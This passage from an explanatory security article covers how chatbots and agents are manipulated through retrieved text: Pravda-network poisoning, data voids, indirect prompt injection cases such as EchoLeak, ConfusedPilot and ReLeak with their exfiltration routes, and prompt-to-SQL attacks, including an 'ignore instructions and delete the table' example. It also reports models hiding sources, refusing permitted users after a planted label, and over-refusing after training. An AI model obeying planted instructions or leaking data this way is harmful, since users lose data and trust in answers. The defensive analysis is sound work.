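One question was whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye. Claude gave the Russian defence ministry's claim, then added that every report it had found came from Russian state media. Mistral gave a different answer each of the eight times it was asked, from a flat yes to a reply that there was no evidence. A single test of a chatbot can therefore be misleading. The GDI calls its claims "contested or false", and a lack of mainstream coverage doesn't by itself make a claim false.

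A third test, for the British think tank Demos, covered a different Russian operation, the Foundation to Battle Injustice. Miller, a co-author, reports that 16.6% of 3,000 answers from five models served the operation's purpose. The blog flyingpenguin objects that the researchers asked leading questions about invented stories and didn't prove that anyone had built the sites for AI.

Researchers testing the same generation of models in the same month can therefore find a failure rate of a quarter or of 70%, depending on what they ask. For someone deciding whether to trust a chatbot, the amount of reliable reporting on the subject is a more useful guide than a single failure rate.

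### The hot dog champion

Early in 2026 the BBC journalist Thomas Germain showed how little work it takes to influence chatbots' answers on a subject that nothing else online covers. He published an article called "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs" on his personal website, which gets little traffic. As he explains in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, the article claimed that the hobby was very popular among tech journalists and cited a contest in South Dakota. ChatGPT and Gemini then credited him with the skill. The work took about 20 minutes, according to Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything*.

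Gizmodo points out that Google's data show essentially no searches for Germain's topic, and no other page contradicted his. The test shows that a new page from an unknown site can quickly reach a chatbot's answer and that the model may treat its claims as true. It doesn't show that he could have changed an answer about who won the last World Cup. His page would have had to outrank thousands of others, and the model would have had to accept its claim despite having read some of them.

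A larger experiment deliberately targeted the same weakness. For *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* (2026), two researchers invented 90 claims about business, health, law, politics and technology. In most cases, they kept a claim only if a chatbot's web search found little or nothing about it.

Some subjects with little coverage are more consequential than hot dogs. There may be almost nothing online about a small company's safety record or a candidate for a town council, and a customer or voter could act on the one page that exists.

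### Choosing sources and admitting ignorance

An operator can rank sites by reliability or exclude the worst ones. NewsGuard says that adding two of its datasets to commercial models "completely eliminated" false answers about a set of Russian claims. Ten leading chatbots had repeated those claims one time in five. NewsGuard sells such data, and if its catalogue already contained the claims in the test, the result is weak evidence about new ones. The GDI tested Claude with a list of 191 excluded sites. Those sites appeared in the search results for 30 of 34 answers without the list, and for only one with it. But the number of answers that agreed with the claim hardly changed, with 10 in one condition and 13 in the other.

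Blocking the sites removed the copies, but the claim was still available elsewhere. NewsGuard had warned of this in 2025, because the network keeps adding domains and takes its stories from sources that stay online. Some of its material also reaches sites that a reliability ranking would favour. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found links to the network among Wikipedia's sources.

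Visible citations let a reader check where a claim came from, but the reader has to recognize the source. In the Harvard study, 30 answers linked to the network without using it to support the false claim, and only one identified the site as a known source of disinformation. Ten presented the matter as "conflicting reports". Citations also send visitors to the sites. Chatbots sent at least 300,000 visits to sanctioned or pro-Kremlin Russian media in the last quarter of 2025, according to 24tv.ua's *Найпопулярніші чат-боти піарять сайти з російською пропагандою*.

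Corroboration, which means accepting a claim only if several sources support it, works when the sources are independent. The Pravda network can put one story from Russian state television on dozens of sites, each in a different language, and a program that counts sites would treat the copies as strong agreement. The web has no upload record like the shop's, so the chatbot has to trace each report to its origin, as Claude did with Volnoye.

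When a claim can be traced only to a single interested party, the safest answer is that no independent source has confirmed it. Where that statement appears in the answer also matters. NPR asked Meta AI whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers treated in France had stayed there illegally. The chatbot attributed the story to the magazine Le Point, which had never published it, and didn't mention until the sixth paragraph that it had found no official confirmation.

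A model may also fail to abstain when it should, because it receives only the pages the search returned and no indication of how little else exists. The search engine can more easily detect thin coverage. Alyukov and colleagues suggest that search engines pass their existing warnings about data voids to the chatbots that use their results. But these warnings would also appear on true stories that only one local newspaper has covered, so a chatbot that refused to answer whenever it received one would be of little use for local news.

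## Instructions hidden in retrieved documents: EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

The false claims in the Pravda network's articles can at worst make a chatbot's answer wrong, but a hidden instruction can change what the system does. Suppose someone emails the shop and hides an instruction for its assistant in the message. An employee later asks about coat returns. The assistant correctly tells her that customers have 30 days, but it also sends other customers' addresses to whoever wrote the email, and checking the answer wouldn't expose the theft.

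Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, gave the first systematic account of these attacks and named them indirect prompt injection. They pointed out that an attacker could leave instructions in text that a model was likely to retrieve, whereas researchers had previously assumed that the attacker would type the prompt. They compared processing this retrieved text to running a stranger's program. They found that instructions on a web page could steer Microsoft's Bing chatbot even when human visitors couldn't see them. They also expected attacks on personal assistants that read email and have access to private data, and two years later a security company demonstrated one on Microsoft 365 Copilot.

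### The four stages of EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their email, files and Teams chats. Outsiders can't query it, but in January 2025 Aim Labs, the research department of Aim Security, found that an outsider could get data out of it by sending an employee one email. The flaw became known as EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711). *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) describes how the attack worked.

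Copilot can search an employee's mailbox, so anyone who knows the employee's address can add text to what it searches by sending an email. The EchoLeak attack began with such an email. Microsoft had a classifier meant to keep injected instructions away from the model, but it didn't flag the email.

The email then had no effect until the employee asked a question that led Copilot to retrieve it. This is the retrieval condition from PoisonedRAG, but here the attacker doesn't know what she will ask. Aim Labs therefore wrote a long email covering several subjects that employees commonly ask about, so that Copilot might retrieve part of it for a question about any of them.

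Once the email was in the prompt, the model followed the email's instructions and picked out the most sensitive information it could find in the prompt, which might come from internal files or from earlier in the conversation. Access controls didn't prevent this because Copilot was working for the employee, who was allowed to read all of it. Ravia calls this an "LLM scope violation", meaning that text from an untrusted source directs the model to use trusted data without the user's consent.

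Finally, the data had to reach the attacker's server. A web address can carry information, as when the address of a search page includes the search term. The model put the stolen data into the address of an image, and the employee's browser automatically requested the image when it displayed the answer. Two controls should have prevented this. One removed outside links from Copilot's answers, but it missed some. The other let the browser load images only from listed sites, but the list included a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch an outside address on request. The data therefore went to Microsoft's server first and from there to the attacker's.

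Microsoft finished fixing the flaw on its servers in May 2025, and the public learned of it on 11 June. In *EchoLeak*, Reddy and Gujral (2025) reconstructed the case from public information. This table includes both the fixes they attribute to Microsoft and others they propose.

| Stage | Boundary that failed | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| An outside email enters the searchable mailbox | The classifier for injected instructions | Strip certain links and images from outside content (Microsoft) |
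| A later question retrieves it | The separation of outside email from internal documents | Option to keep outside email out of some answers (Microsoft, reportedly) |
| The model gathers private data | The separation of instructions from data in the prompt | Answer from sources of one trust level at a time (proposed) |
| The browser sends the data out | The link filter and the list of approved sites | A stricter list, with images loaded through a controlled proxy (proposed) |

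Microsoft rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10, or critical. The US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5, or high, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). In both records, the attack requires no account and no action by the victim. Microsoft said it knew of no attacks on customers that used the flaw. It was well placed to check, since the requests passed through its servers, but a victim would have had little to report. Aim Labs got Copilot to leave the email out of its list of sources, and Reddy and Gujral note that the employee would have seen at most what looked like a broken link or image.

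Ravia describes EchoLeak as the first "zero-click" vulnerability of its kind in a major AI application. Researchers had already found a similar leak in Copilot, but the data left only if the user clicked a link. In February 2024, according to *Trust No AI* (2024), they showed that a phishing email could make Copilot search the user's inbox and hide what it found in that link. Microsoft fixed the flaw that July. Reddy and Gujral call earlier attacks largely theoretical, which understates a long series of demonstrations on real products.

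### Private data, untrusted text and a way out

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) lists many of those demonstrations and names more than a dozen affected products, starting with ChatGPT in April 2023. EchoLeak met all three conditions of the trifecta: the employee's files were the private data, the email was the untrusted content, and the automatic image request was the means of sending data out.

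A simple model shows why removing a condition is different from making an attack less likely. For a given question, let r be the probability that the system retrieves the attacker's email, f the probability that the model then follows it, and c the probability that the data gets out. The probability of a leak is

p = r × f × c

and over n questions, if each is independent of the others, the probability of at least one leak is

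1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose that r is 0.05, f is 0.5 and c is 1. Then p is only 2.5%, but the probability of a leak after 100 questions is 92%. A defence that cuts f to 0.05 lowers this to 22%, which is still bad for a company with thousands of employees. If the system has no way to send data out, c is zero and so is the probability of a leak, however many questions people ask. The probability is also zero if no outside text can enter the prompt, which makes r zero, or if the prompt contains nothing private.

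The shop could remove any of the three. An assistant that answers only from the public help pages has no private data to leak. An assistant that reads the order records but not customers' messages is harder for an outsider to reach, as long as the records leave out anything customers typed. The shop could also let the assistant read both the records and the messages, but show its answers as plain text, without links or images, and give it no tools that contact the outside world.

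This last option has a drawback, since employees may want the assistant to link to a courier's page or email a customer. It also prevents only data theft. If the assistant can edit records, a hidden instruction could still make it delete an order, and an attacker could still mislead employees without receiving any data.

### ConfusedPilot and the report that overrides all others

*ConfusedPilot* (RoyChowdhury, Luo and colleagues, 2024) examines what a dishonest employee could do to Copilot's answers with a single shared document. In the paper's invented company, a sales manager named Alice writes a report showing that jacket sales have risen. Eve, who works under her, shares a false report in which they have fallen. Eve can't change Alice's report, but Copilot can access both when Bob, the sales director, asks about jackets. In the first test, Copilot summarized both reports and linked to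 each, so Bob could see that they disagreed.

Eve then added a sentence stating that her report took precedence over all other documents, and Copilot presented only her version. When she added an instruction not to cite the report, Copilot gave the same false account without a source. When she also labelled the report confidential, Copilot refused to answer Bob's question, even though Alice's report was still there and he had permission to read it.

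CorruptRAG gets a similar result by describing the correct answer as outdated. That is a false claim about the facts, whereas Eve's sentence is an order about which documents to use, but an attack can use both. One sentence that RoyChowdhury and colleagues tried calls its own document the most recent and then forbids the use of any other. A filter that removed the order would leave the claim, and CorruptRAG's results suggest that the claim alone can be enough.

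A deleted document can still influence Copilot's answers until Copilot next updates its index. After Eve deleted her report, Bob still received the false account, with a link that no longer worked. If Bob has saved the answer in a planning document, Copilot can retrieve the false figures from there even after the original is gone from the index. The same delay creates a privacy risk when someone briefly shares a confidential file by mistake, because Copilot may index it before the owner stops sharing it.

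The answers printed in the paper are best read as illustrations. One combines Eve's falling trends with Alice's sales figures. In the deletion example, Copilot left out Alice's report even though Eve's contained no added instruction, which doesn't fit the result of the first test. But the finding that a document can suppress others is consistent with EchoLeak, where Copilot also followed an instruction about which sources to mention.

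### Other ways out

Since EchoLeak, researchers have found several leaks that use different routes, two of them involving ChatGPT. One of these, ShadowLeak, targeted ChatGPT's Deep Research agent when a user had connected it to Gmail. An email with visually hidden instructions led the agent to search the inbox and visit a web address containing what it found. *Compositional Threat Analysis* points out that the request came from OpenAI's computers, so an employer that monitors its staff's browsers and laptops might see nothing unusual. Researchers reported the flaw to OpenAI in June 2025, and OpenAI fixed it in early August.

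The other ChatGPT flaw didn't require an internet connection. ChatGPT runs code for a user in an isolated container that can't contact other accounts' containers. But all the containers could reach an internal service for installing software and attach notes to the items stored there. Researchers at the security company Check Point used these notes to pass instructions to another account's session and get data back, as TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages* reports. In their demonstration, they retrieved email from the victim's Gmail account. The attacker first had to get the victim to use a prompt or shared conversation that told ChatGPT to look at the notes. OpenAI has since closed this route.

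In January 2026, the security company Miggo disclosed a flaw in Google's Gemini that let an attacker use calendar entries both to deliver instructions and to extract data. The attacker sent an invitation with instructions in its description. When the user later asked Gemini about their schedule, Gemini read the invitation along with the other appointments. It then created a new event containing a summary of the user's private meetings, which the attacker could read in many company calendars. A filter for outside links would not have helped, because the data never left the calendar.

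Researchers at Varonis found another data leak in Copilot, SearchLeak (CVE-2026-42824), reported in 2026. The instruction was in a link that the victim had to click, so the attack didn't depend on a retrieved document, but the data got out in a similar way to EchoLeak. According to SC Media's *SearchLeak vulnerability allows data theft from Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise*, Copilot's answer contained an image address that sent the data to Bing's image search, which the browser was allowed to contact, and Bing then requested the attacker's page. Microsoft fixed the flaw, and ThaiCERT's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Could Allow Data Theft Through a Link Click* mentions no active exploitation.

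The team that found EchoLeak, which now belongs to Cato Networks, published three more leaks on 3 December 2026 under the name ReLeak. They needed only an email and an ordinary request to Copilot, with no click. Infosecurity Magazine's *Three Zero-Click Vulnerabilities Discovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot* describes the routes:

| Route | What carried the data out | Microsoft's repair |
|---|---|---|
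| Image in an answer | Bing fetched the image's address | 15 November |
| Document created by Copilot | Microsoft's background software opened an address inside the file | 11 November |
| Code run by Copilot | The code contacted an outside server directly | 17 September |

The team reported the flaws between 29 July and 20 August, according to Punto Informatico's *ReLeak*, so at least one route stayed open for almost three months after Microsoft learned of it. Cato knew of no affected customers. Its researchers complained that Microsoft had made "too little progress" since EchoLeak. Cato has an interest in criticising Microsoft, since Ravia's account of EchoLeak also promotes the team's protective software, but the repeated failures support the complaint.

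### Can a filter catch the instructions?

Microsoft's classifier missed the emails in both EchoLeak and ReLeak. These failures show that a determined team can get past it, but not how many other attacks it stops. Ravia attributes part of the difficulty to a shortage of realistic training examples. A more basic problem is that ordinary business email is full of instructions. A colleague might legitimately write "Please send me the latest price list," and a classifier has to judge from the text whether the request is meant for a person or is an attempt to steer the assistant.

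Even a detector that catches 95% of planted instructions, as one did in the CorruptRAG experiments, would get what Willison considers a failing grade in web security, where an attacker can simply try again. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of getting through, the probability that at least one of 20 emails would succeed is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

Assuming independence favors the defender, because an attacker who finds one wording that works can reuse it on other targets until the vendor notices. Cato's researchers also used AI agents to generate and test wordings. False alarms are a problem too, since at that detector's rate of 20%, the assistant couldn't use ten of the 50 legitimate messages an employee might receive in a day.

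### Labelling outside text

Another approach is to put tags around text from outside the organization and tell the model not to obey any instructions between them. Reddy and Gujral expect this to help against an attack like EchoLeak, but they ran no experiments, so their table of defences contains only predictions.

Zhang and colleagues tested a similar method, adding a warning to the prompt, and most planted instructions still worked. Ye and colleagues' results on role confusion suggest that a tag may stop a crude command but fail against one written in the user's style. Neither study tested Copilot, and a model specially trained on a particular set of tags might do better.

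The information behind the tag is more useful when ordinary software acts on it before the model runs. Copilot's software can check whether an email came from outside the organization. If it never puts outside email in the same prompt as internal files, instructions in the email can't make the model combine the two. Reddy and Gujral point out that under this rule EchoLeak "fails by design". They would allow exceptions when the user asks for a summary of a specific outside email, which is safe as long as the prompt contains no other private information.

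The rule would make Copilot less useful to a salesperson who wants to compare a customer's email with the internal price list. It also treats everything written inside the organization as trustworthy, so it would not protect against Eve's report.

### Blocking the way out

Willison observes that vendors usually respond to a leak by closing the route the data took. For instance, *Trust No AI* reports that Amazon dealt with a flaw in its business assistant by no longer displaying links. This kind of limit works even when the model has followed the attacker's instructions.

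Such a limit failed in the Copilot cases because the list of approved sites controlled which server the browser contacted, but not where that server sent the data next. A Teams service forwarded the data in EchoLeak, and Bing did so in SearchLeak and ReLeak. The list works only if no approved service fetches addresses that an outsider can choose. This is hard to ensure at a company with as many services as Microsoft, and each new feature may add another service.

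A browser's list also doesn't affect requests that come from outside a browser, such as those made by the background software in ReLeak. Developers therefore need to block outgoing connections at every component that handles the model's output, then test that the block works. Cato's researchers sent data out of the environment where Copilot runs code, although Microsoft's documentation described it as closed to outgoing traffic.

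This is easier for a small shop, because it can give up features that Microsoft's customers expect. When an employee needs an answer that draws on both a customer's email and the order records, the assistant can display plain text on a page that loads nothing from elsewhere. The employee then copies what the customer needs into a reply herself, so she can see what she is sending and to whom.

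## Models that write database queries: the prompt-to-SQL experiments

When an employee asks about the shop's orders, a model writes an SQL query and the database runs it. If the query has a syntax error, the database rejects it and the employee can see that something went wrong. An error is harder to notice when the query runs but returns the answer to a different question, and a model can write such a query even when no attacker is involved.

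### A valid query for the wrong question

Suppose the orders table has four rows:

| order_id | customer_id | order_date | amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | 7 | 3 March | £80 |
| 102 | 7 | 9 March | £120 |
| 103 | 8 | 12 March | £50 |
| 104 | 9 | 2 April | £200 |

The employee asks how many customers ordered in March, and the model writes:

`SELECT COUNT(*) FROM orders WHERE order_date BETWEEN '2026-03-01' AND '2026-03-31';`

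The database returns 3, the number of orders. Only two customers placed them, so the query should have used `COUNT(DISTINCT customer_id)`. The assistant replies that three customers ordered in March, and the number looks plausible. The application could also show what the query counted ("three orders placed in March"), but the model that made the mistake may repeat it if it writes this description.

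In *Benchmarking Text-to-SQL under Role-Based Access Control*, Fei, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on BIRD, a standard benchmark that uses large databases from several professions. The models' execution accuracy on its 1,534 development questions ranged from 22% to 54%. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored 65% on the simple questions and 28% on the hardest.

These scores are probably lower than a well-built system would get today, because each model received one plain prompt with no worked examples and stronger models have come out since. Some of the failures were queries that didn't run, which wouldn't mislead users. But LiveSQLBench, which imitates the work of a large company's database staff, is harder than BIRD, and the highest score on it was 27%.

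### Why parameterized queries don't help

In ordinary SQL injection, an outsider changes a query that a programmer wrote. Suppose the shop's website lets a visitor look up an order by number, and a careless programmer has joined the visitor's text to the end of a command:

`"SELECT * FROM orders WHERE order_id = " + input`

If the visitor types 101, the database returns one order. If he types `101 OR TRUE`, the condition is true for every row, so the database returns all four orders.

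A parameterized query has a placeholder for the visitor's text, as in `SELECT * FROM orders WHERE order_id = ?`. The database works out the structure of the command before it fills in the value, so it treats "101 OR TRUE" as a badly formed order number. SQL injection flaws still occur where programmers neglect this protection, as on McKinsey's internal AI platform.

Parameterized queries prevent SQL injection by keeping user input in a placeholder within a command that someone wrote in advance. In text-to-SQL, the model writes the whole command after reading the visitor's message, so there is no placeholder to keep the message in. If the message leads the model to write a query that lists every order, that query is ordinary and well-formed. Pedro, Coimbra and colleagues point out in *Prompt-to-SQL Injections in LLM-Integrated Web Applications* (2025) that tools that check SQL for injected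 fragments therefore have nothing to flag.

A developer can restore this protection by writing a set of fixed queries and letting the model only choose one and supply the values. Pedro and colleagues recommend this where possible. It works for a customer tracking a coat she ordered, as long as her customer number comes from her login and not from the model. It is less useful to a manager who asks questions the developer didn't anticipate.

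### Seven attacks on a job site

The same research group had begun studying these attacks, which it named prompt-to-SQL injections, in 2023 with *From Prompt Injections to SQL Injection Attacks* (Pedro, Carreira and colleagues). The group mainly tested LangChain, a popular framework for connecting models to other software. LangChain offers a "chain", which runs one query per question, and an agent, which can run several. The researchers also reproduced the attacks on LlamaIndex, a rival framework with very similar text-to-SQL code.

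The researchers built a small job site with a chatbot and two database tables, one for users and one for job postings. The chatbot's database account could read, change or delete anything, so the model was the only safeguard against a visitor doing the same. In some tests, they added restrictions to the model's prompt. The results table shows how often each attack worked in 20 attempts with GPT-3.5.

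| Attack | Prompt | Chain | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the users table | Unrestricted | 100% | 100% |
| Change a user's record | Unrestricted | 100% | 100% |
| List every user's details | Unrestricted | 100% | 100% |
| Delete the users table | Forbids changes to data | 100% | 100% |
| Read another user's email address | Forbids reading others' data | 100% | 100% |
| Hide all jobs from other users, through a planted job posting | Restricted | 100% | 60% |
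| Change another user's email address, through a planted job posting | Restricted | Not possible | 100% |

When the prompt had no restrictions, an attacker could delete data simply by asking the model to do it. Restrictions in the prompt stopped some simple attempts. For example, when the prompt told the model to refuse any command that changed data, a message telling it to ignore its instructions and delete the table failed. But a longer message worked every time. It imitated the layout of LangChain's own prompt and included a fake record showing that the deletion had already succeeded.

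Under the restriction on reading, the model had the user's ID and an instruction never to return anyone else's data. When user 1 asked for user 2's email address, the model wrote a query that required the ID to be both 1 and 2, which matched nothing. When user 1 then claimed to be user 2, the model dropped the condition and returned the address.

In the last two attacks, the attacker puts instructions in a job posting instead of typing them into the chatbot, and the chatbot retrieves them when someone else asks about jobs. This is indirect prompt injection, as in EchoLeak, but the instructions are in a database row instead of an email. One planted posting made the chatbot report that there were no jobs. The other made the agent replace a user's email address with the attacker's and then answer the original question as if nothing had happened. The attacker could then take over the account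 by requesting a new password. In a later demonstration on Supabase, a database service, the instructions were in a support ticket.

The 100% rates measure how often a finished attack works when repeated. Attackers of this kind revise their messages until one works, so a first attempt would succeed less often.

Pedro and colleagues then tried six other models, including GPT-4, Llama 2 and Google's PaLM 2. Two were too unreliable to run as agents. The attacks worked on the rest, though PaLM 2 and Llama 2 carried out the last one imperfectly, revealing it in the answer or repeating the change endlessly. GPT-4 was the hardest to manipulate. In the 2023 tests, they couldn't get it to change the email address, but they had succeeded by the conference version of the paper. A model that resists one attack may therefore still be vulnerable to a better-written one. All these models are now old, and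 newer ones may well refuse the same messages.

### Five open-source applications

A job site with an unrestricted database account is an easy target, so the researchers also tested five open-source applications from GitHub. They installed copies on their own machines and hired two security analysts, who had up to three hours per application.

The analysts planted text that manipulated the answers in all five applications. They also got around the restrictions on changing data in the four that let the model write to the database. The fifth, Dataherald, had code that rejected any query that would change data, so this attack failed whatever the model wrote. Na2SQL's code ran only one query per question, so a planted instruction couldn't trigger a second one.

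The analysts succeeded in 22 of 23 cases, each a combination of an application, a model and an applicable attack. A small model that the researchers had trained to write attacks succeeded in 11 cases, with up to 40 attempts at each. None of the applications tried to stop one user from reading another's data, so the analysts could not test that kind of restriction.

Five applications are a small sample, and two came from the same repository of examples. Many commercial products may have better protection. *Words Become SQL* (Pedro, Coimbra and colleagues, 2025) acknowledges that public reports of customers' databases being destroyed this way are rare, but it lists three published vulnerabilities in frameworks that ran model-written queries with little or no filtering.

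### Four defences and their costs

The 2023 version tested four defences on a bookshop application with about two million customer reviews.

| Defence | Attacks it stopped | Average cost | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only database account | Deleting or changing data | Negligible | The model can still read every row in the tables it may use |
| Query rewriting | Reading other users' data | 1.87 ms | Planted instructions still reach the model |
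| Preloading the user's own data | Reading other users' data | 0.7 ms | Large amounts of data don't fit in the prompt |
| Second model as a guard | Planted instructions | About 0.4 s | The guard can miss an attack |

A read-only account applies the principle of least privilege to the chatbot, while the rest of the website uses a separate account that can change data. If the model writes a command to delete the users table, the database rejects it, whatever prompt the attacker used. In the conference version, Pedro and colleagues replaced this defence with a program that checks each query and allows only SELECT statements, because they wanted defences they could build into LangChain. A developer can use both, so that a mistake in the checking program doesn't expose the data to changes.

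Pedro and colleagues object that permissions apply only to whole tables. This is true of the roles they set up, but PostgreSQL, the database they used, also has row-level security, which they didn't test.

Preloading means fetching the user's own records before the conversation and placing them in the prompt. With customer 7's two orders in the prompt, the model can tell her what she spent without querying the database. In the researchers' software, the model could still write a query if it judged the preloaded data insufficient. Preloading guarantees privacy only if the developer also removes the model's access to other customers' data. Preloading also can't help a manager who wants to compare thousands of orders.

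The guard is a second model that reads the query results before the first model does and stops the process if they seem to contain instructions. In these tests, only the guard stopped a planted posting from hiding the jobs, because that attack uses a permitted query and changes nothing in the database.

A GPT-3.5 guard caught 55% of 60 planted instructions when it saw only the query results, 88% when it also saw the user's question, and all of them when it also had to write down its reasoning. In a larger test, it missed about five of 1,120 malicious texts. But a language model had generated many of those texts by rewording the analysts' attacks, so the test gives little evidence of how well the guard would handle new kinds of attack or instructions aimed at the guard itself.

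The guard also raised no false alarms on 150 harmless results, all written by GPT-4. Even if the results had been typical, a guard with a false alarm rate of 2% would pass such a test about one time in twenty:

(1 − 0.02)¹⁵⁰ ≈ 5%

For a shop that handles 1,000 questions a day, a rate of 2% would mean 20 blocked answers.

### One customer's view of the orders table

Query rewriting protects data without judging whether a message is malicious. Suppose customer 7 has logged in and talked the model into writing a query for everyone's orders:

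`SELECT order_id, amount FROM orders;`

Before the database runs it, a program replaces the table's name with a smaller query that selects only her rows:

`SELECT order_id, amount FROM (SELECT * FROM orders WHERE customer_id = 7) AS my_orders;`

The database runs the inner query first, so the model's query only ever works on orders 101 and 102. Other queries come out the same way:

| What the model's query asks for | On the full table | On customer 7's rows |
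|---|---|---|
| All orders | 101, 102, 103, 104 | 101, 102 |
| Customer 8's orders | 103 | None |
| The total of all amounts | £450 | £200 |
| The largest amount | £200 | £120 |

The protection doesn't depend on having thought of each query. Let Q be any query that reads only the orders table, and let O be that table. Rewriting replaces Q(O) with Q(O₇), where

O₇ = the rows of O in which customer_id = 7

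Changing, adding or deleting other customers' orders doesn't affect O₇, so it doesn't affect Q(O₇) either. The result therefore can't reveal anything about those orders, whatever SQL the model produces.

The argument holds only if the program finds every reference to the table, including those in nested queries, and also covers other tables that hold the same information, such as invoices. Pedro and colleagues used their own parser, and a parser that misses an unusual way of naming a table leaves that table unprotected.

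A developer can avoid relying on the parser by creating the smaller table as a view, a stored query that the database presents as a table. The developer gives the chatbot's account permission to read the view but not the orders table, so the database rejects any query that reads that table directly. Row-level security does much the same without a separate view.

The number 7 must come from the login system. If it came from the conversation, the customer could claim to be someone else, as user 1 did on the job site. Some developers store the customer's number in a database session setting that the view reads, which can create a similar problem. If a generated query can change that setting, the model can switch to customer 8 before querying the orders.

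Even with the view, the model's answer can be wrong. If customer 7 asks how many orders the shop has taken, the query returns 2, and the assistant may present this as the shop's total. The developer should tell the model which rows it can see, even though the database enforces the limit.

### Can a model enforce the rules itself?

A shop's staff need different access limits from its customers. Under role-based access control, the administrator gives permissions to roles, such as warehouse worker or accountant, and each employee gets the permissions of their role. If the model could follow these rules, it would refuse a forbidden question with a useful explanation, so the employee wouldn't just get a database error.

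In July 2026, Fei and colleagues tested whether language models follow access permissions when writing database queries. They used a language model to generate plausible roles and permissions for 53 databases from BIRD, LiveSQLBench and an older benchmark called Spider, and four specialists reviewed the roles and permissions. Pairing the roles with the benchmarks' questions gave 21,502 cases. In each case, the model under test received the role's permissions in its prompt and had to write a permitted query or refuse.

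The table shows violations as a share of all cases. A violation is a query that uses forbidden data, or any query written when the model should have refused.

| Model | Correct on BIRD without access rules | Violations, Spider | Violations, BIRD | Violations, LiveSQLBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 54% | 5% | 8% | 13% |
| GPT-5 | 43% | 3% | 10% | 18% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 Reasoning | 40% | 2% | 9% | 27% |
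| DeepSeek V3.2 Coder | 38% | 34% | 50% | 45% |
| Snowflake Arctic R1 7B | 42% | 49% | 65% | 82% |
| *Cases that call for a refusal* | | *47%* | *65%* | *76%* |

The last row shows roughly how a model would score if it never refused. Snowflake's model, built specifically for text-to-SQL, scored no better, although it wrote SQL about as accurately as GPT-5. Accuracy on an ordinary benchmark therefore does little to predict whether a model will follow access rules.

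The violation rates for the better models look lower than they should because the totals include many permitted questions. On BIRD, GPT-5's violations amount to as many as 16% of the questions it should have refused (10.5 ÷ 65). These were ordinary benchmark questions, unlike the messages on the job site, which were meant to trick the model.

But a violation doesn't always expose forbidden data. GPT-5-mini, a smaller model, averaged 194 violations per run through BIRD's 1,534 questions. In 126 of them, it used only permitted columns when it should have refused. For example, an employee who isn't allowed to see amounts might ask for March's revenue and get the number of orders instead, which reveals nothing secret but correctly answers a different question.

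When Fei and colleagues hid the forbidden columns by describing only the permitted part of the database, GPT-5-mini's violation rate on BIRD rose from 13% to 27%. The model answered more often from the columns it was shown, and it also guessed the names of hidden ones. DeepSeek V3.2 Coder's rate fell from 50% to 40%, which is still far too high for the method to be reliable.

Extra training reduced violations but made the models refuse too often. After a Llama 3 model specialized in SQL was trained on cases built from Spider, its violation rate on Spider fell from 50% to 6%. It also began refusing permitted questions in 20% of all cases. On BIRD, which it was not trained on, it correctly answered only 17% of the permitted questions, down from 38%. Putting worked examples in the prompt improved one model's results and worsened another's.

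These tests mostly cover limits on columns, but the shop needs to limit which rows each customer can see. Fei and colleagues tested row limits in a small trial of 298 cases from five databases. GPT-5 broke the rules in 2% of cases and wrongly refused in 9%. A 2% rate is low for a benchmark but would be unacceptable for customers' private orders, especially since an attacker can ask again.

An earlier study, *Role-Conditioned Refusals* (Klisura, Khoury and colleagues, 2025), also examined whether models refuse requests based on the user's role. According to Fei and colleagues, it used Spider and BIRD with roles written by hand and only queries that read data. The newer benchmark adds commands that change data. Fei and colleagues want models to refuse sensibly before a query reaches the database's own checks, which would stay in place in case the model fails to do so.

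### When permitted queries do the damage

A data agent plans an analysis, runs a series of queries, processes the results in a language such as Python and writes a report. In *Data Agents Under Attack* (June 2026), Wang, Wang and colleagues tested attacks on six of these systems: DeepAnalyze, DataInterpreter, LAMBDA, DB-GPT, Databricks Genie and Google's BigQuery. They identified eight kinds of vulnerability, turned them into 14 attack techniques and reported substantial weaknesses across the systems. The attackers in their tests could only send messages or supply data, and couldn't alter the model, the database or its access rules.

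Some of these attacks stay within the permissions that a database checks. Suppose a manager is allowed to see totals but not individual orders. She asks for the total for all of March and then for the total up to 11 March, and gets £250 and £200. Both queries are allowed. But only one order came in after 11 March, so she knows it was for £50. An agent that breaks an analysis into many small queries may reveal such a figure without anyone planning it. The benchmark by Fei and colleagues doesn't count this as a violation, because each query uses only permitted data.

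A developer could refuse to report totals that cover only a few orders, but these two totals might each cover thousands of orders and differ by only one order. The system would have to compare each new query with what the same person had already learned.

Another attack changes what the data appear to mean. In an example from *Data Agents Under Attack*, the agent should use revenue figures as stored according to the database's own notes, but multiply them by 1.5 according to a planted file. The agent has no rule about which source takes priority and follows the file. On the shop's four orders, it would report revenue of £675 instead of £450, even though the query is permitted and the stored amounts are correct. The developer again needs provenance here, with a rule that the agent accepts definitions only from the people who maintain the database.

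An attacker can also exhaust the database with a valid query. To combine two tables, a database matches rows that share a value. If a value occurs m times in one table and n times in the other, the result contains m × n rows for that value alone. With 10,000 in each, that is

10,000 × 10,000 = 100 million rows

Someone who can add records to a table can therefore make a harmless question require a great deal of computation, and the agent usually can't predict this from the column names. A read-only account doesn't prevent it. The administrator can limit how long each query may run, using a setting the agent can't change, and can also limit the agent's total query time. Without the second limit, the agent could respond to each cancelled query by trying a slightly different one.

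## A support ticket read by an agent with full database access: the Supabase demonstration

A restricted database account limits the damage from a bad query, whoever caused it. But developers often work with an unrestricted account, because they need to create tables, repair records and view all the data. In mid-2025 the AI security company General Analysis demonstrated the risk of letting a coding agent use such an account.

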